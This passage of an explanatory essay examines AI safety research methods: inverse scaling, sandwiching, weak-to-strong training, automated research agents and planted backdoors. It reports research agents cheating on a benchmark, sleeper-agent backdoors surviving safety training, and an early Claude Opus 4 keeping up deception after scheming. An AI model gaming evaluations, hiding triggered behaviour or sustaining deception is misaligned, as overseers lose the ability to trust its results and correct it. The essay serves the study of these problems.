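| NeQA | Answer questions containing the word "not" | Worse, then slightly better |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with different words | Worse, then better |
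| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Worse |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore any instructions that come later | Worse |

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier task that can distract a model. In one winning task, the model must round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, which gives 94000. On this account, a small model guesses, a medium-sized one reliably picks 93786.33 because it has learned to round to two decimal places, and a large enough one can tell the two instructions apart. Performance would therefore fall and then improve as models grow, though they call the explanation speculative and did not test it.

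Even when performance recovers after falling, models may not have solved the task. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, including NeQA and Memo Trap, larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones. But when Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the four remaining tasks no longer showed inverse scaling.

Performance can also improve with model size and then deteriorate, as McKenzie and colleagues found on the Prompt Injection task. They relate this to the fear that a system might behave well until it can recognise when people are watching it. In 2023, before the recent evidence on evaluation awareness, they wrote that nobody had yet found such a case.

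TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, has had a similar history. In early experiments, larger models gave fewer true answers, which McKenzie and colleagues cite as inverse scaling. But in Ren's 2024 data, scores rose with capability. Someone extrapolating from the early results would have expected the problem to keep growing.

These reversals should worry anyone who tests a safety method on four sizes of open-weight model and extrapolates from the results. At the recent rate, the computing power behind leading models grows four and a half times in about 11 months, and over half of the contest's trends changed direction across a gap of that size. The contest had selected tasks with unusual trends, so ordinary benchmark results are probably more stable. Still, whether a method's results improve or worsen as models grow is only weak evidence of whether it will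 work for advanced AI.

Researchers have since found other kinds of inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse. These problems make up between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of each benchmark. The paper reports a very large effect, but only on problems selected because larger models did worse on them, which inflates the figure. The result still shows that an average score can rise while a minority of answers get worse.

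Developers can also optimize for inverse scaling tasks. Adding questions with "not" to the training data can raise a model's NeQA score without fixing its tendency to do a familiar task instead of the requested one. The explanations the contest prompted will probably stay useful longer than the tasks, because they suggest where to look for new examples.

### People who know less than the model

Other researchers try to build a present-day experiment with the same structure as a future problem. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed one that became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, people without medical training use a model to answer medical questions, and doctors check the answers afterwards. The non-experts represent everyone who will have to supervise advanced AI. The doctors' checks let researchers find out whether the supervision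 method worked. These checks have no equivalent in the future problem, since no one will be able to check a system that exceeds all experts.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported an early trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They describe an inner loop, in which non-experts try to get good work out of the model, and an outer loop, in which researchers improve the method and try again. Their participants simply asked a chatbot about two sets of hard questions. This worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well", and Bowman and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

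A sandwiching experiment needs to compare non-experts using the model with both non-experts alone and the model alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts alone get 50 percent right, the model alone gets 65 percent, and experts get 90 percent. If non-experts using the model also get 65 percent, they may just be copying its answers. If they get 75 percent, they have caught some of its mistakes, which supervision requires.

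Sandwiching suits method B well. The student could recruit people who can barely program, give them programs too long for them to understand, and see whether the second model's warnings help. Professional programmers would check the verdicts. This reproduces a supervisor who knows less than the system. It can't reveal mistakes that the experts make too, because their answers are the standard. It also doesn't show what happens when the model tries to mislead its supervisors, unless the experimenters instruct or train it to do so.

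*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes another difficulty, which arises when there are no experts to consult. If a system seems to be misbehaving, its supervisors can't easily tell whether it is wrong or has understood something they haven't. In a sandwiching experiment, experts can quickly settle the question.

Sandwiching can become a benchmark, with the non-experts' accuracy as the score. Researchers already do some optimisation in the outer loop, when they revise their method after seeing what the experts say. But each attempt takes many hours of people's time, so nobody can make a thousand attempts in a week. The time required also discourages academics, and very few of the safety papers in Silva's count included studies of people. The experiment also gets harder to set up as models improve, because it needs questions that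 are hard for the model but not for the experts, and there are fewer of those each year.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Replacing the non-experts with a small model removes most of the cost. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the resulting experiment, weak-to-strong training, as an application of sandwiching. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI. It has three steps:

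1. Train a small model on correct answers, and have it label new questions. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The second step gives the student's score, and the third gives the ceiling. Suppose the small model gets 60 percent right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher, and 1 if it matched the ceiling.

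The student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked, so the teacher only has to bring that out. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 on 22 standard language tests, the student typically recovered about half the gap. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, it recovered nearly 80 percent.

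Burns and colleagues also trained models to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task at the centre of method A. Recovery was particularly poor on this task, which matters most for current practice, and they concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work. None of their improvements helped consistently on every kind of task.

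This experiment reproduces a supervisor whose mistakes the system could avoid. Burns and colleagues name two features of advanced AI that are missing:

- A superhuman model will probably know very well how people think, so it could easily learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. GPT-4 may have no comparable knowledge of how a small model errs, so it has less temptation to copy those errors. This is the camera problem from eliciting latent knowledge, in a form that present models may find easier to avoid.
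- GPT-4 learned from text by people who could already do the test tasks. Nobody has written texts that demonstrate superhuman work, so knowledge of that kind may be harder to bring out.

Later work suggests that the second difference matters. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) varied how well the student model's first stage of training had prepared it for a task. When that preparation was poor, the student failed to improve on its teacher, however informative the teacher was. If the same is true of large language models, a high PGR on familiar tasks is little evidence about tasks that no human text covers.

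Theorists have also tried to work out when the student's disagreements with its teacher are improvements. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies the opposite case, where the student is confidently wrong about questions on which its teacher is unsure. It calls these errors "blind-spot deception", although a model can make them without any intention to deceive. A supervisor who sees a confident student disagree can't tell from a PGR of 0.8 which case she is facing. The score means only that the student missed a fifth of the possible improvement, and that shortfall could come from harmless slips or from the mistakes she most needed to catch.

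### Four GPUs are enough

Weak-to-strong training suits academics very well. Burns and colleagues list three advantages: researchers can use any pair of models, they don't need the best ones, and they get quick feedback because no people are involved. The student with method B could run it on her four GPUs without paying raters.

Academics have taken up the subject. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites at least four papers on it from two leading conferences in 2025. Judging by their titles, all four are theoretical, so researchers did more than compete for the highest PGR, though some did compete. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the student decide when to ignore its teacher, and claims better results than the best earlier methods. It also acknowledges that its teacher and student differ only in size, while future systems may also differ in how they reason and plan. The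 same caveat applies to method A. Such papers are still progress, because they address supervision by a weaker judge, which a benchmark of school mathematics does not.

A technical weakness of PGR as a target is that it becomes more sensitive to error as the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling shrinks. In the example above, the gap was 30 points, so a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by about 0.03. If the teacher scored 85 and the ceiling were 90, the same error would change it by 0.2. A group that wanted an impressive PGR could choose a pair of models with a small gap and report the luckiest run.

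### From 0.23 to 0.97 in five days

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested how far intensive optimisation could raise PGR. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared their findings and could submit predictions for scoring without limit.

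Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports how two of the agents' methods performed on new subjects. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on programming. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programming. The researchers had allowed some tuning for each new subject.

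In the next test, which was closer to real use, the researchers applied only one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 on the chat data, so the highest-scoring method may not have been tested on Sonnet 4. The researchers also suspect that they applied the method badly. Even so, both Anthropic and Wen and colleagues say that the agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they are given.

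This is one of the closest cases so far to the worry about academic research. Researchers designed a problem to resemble the supervision of advanced AI, and agents found methods that more than tripled the previous score on it. One of those methods produced no measurable improvement when tried on a stronger model. But the stronger model was also a present-day model, and one failed attempt can't show that the approach is useless.

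The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the programming problems, one ran the code against some tests to see whether it worked. Researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but the cheating shows how the stand-in differs from the real problem. Supervisors wouldn't need a weak teacher if they could run a test to see whether an advanced system's work was correct.

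Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. This supports the rule from the vault example, that a researcher should settle on a method first and look at the hidden answers once. It also shows how far ordinary benchmark practice is from following that rule.

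Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. It chose weak-to-strong training because the problem has a single objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems are much less tidy. The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A test that nine agents try and fail to cheat on would now be a rarer academic contribution than a record benchmark score.

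### Models with a planted flaw

Weak-to-strong training uses a student that has no aims of its own. To study systems that hide bad behaviour, some researchers train bad behaviour into a model and then test whether anyone can find or remove it. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues had already described a version of this problem, in which a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building works normally except that it admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

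Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models in 2024 and called the results sleeper agents. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the models behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The team then applied the usual safety training, including examples of good answers, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often in tests while the backdoor still worked.

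Ordinary testing would probably miss such a flaw. If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 90 percent chance of not including it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

In the experiment, the researchers planted a flaw that stays hidden during testing, so they know for certain that it is there. The experiment can't show whether ordinary training would produce such a flaw, or whether one that arose by itself would be as hard to remove. A planted backdoor might be unusually hard to remove because someone trained it in on purpose. It might also be unusually easy to find because it depends on one odd phrase, which a system waiting for a real chance of success would not.

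Evidence from models without planted flaws is more limited. The survey reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had no planted backdoor, and found that after scheming it sometimes kept up its deception when questioned. But persisting through a conversation is much less than surviving further training, so this finding only partly fills the gap.

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden aim and kept it secret from the teams looking for it. This is closer to the real situation than a test in which a method's inventors already know the flaw. But an auditor of advanced AI, unlike these teams, would not know whether there was anything to find. The teams might have searched less patiently if half the models had no hidden aim.

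Planted flaws could easily become a benchmark. An academic can put a backdoor in a small open-weight model and compare removal methods by how often the trigger still works afterward. Research groups would then have a reason to look for traces of the planting, such as the marks that brief extra training leaves on a model's weights. A method that relied on those traces would score well but miss a flaw that had developed gradually.

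Adversarial training shows the same problem with a simpler score. A benchmark that counted bad behaviour on known prompts would have rewarded adversarial training even when the model had only learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. Organisers could make it harder to score well without fixing the flaw by having one group plant a new flaw each round, in a different way, while another group searches without knowing what it is. Some models should have no flaw, so that false alarms count against a method. A method that still did well after twenty rounds would have passed a much better test than a fixed set of backdoors, though it would only have been tested on flaws that somebody had thought of.
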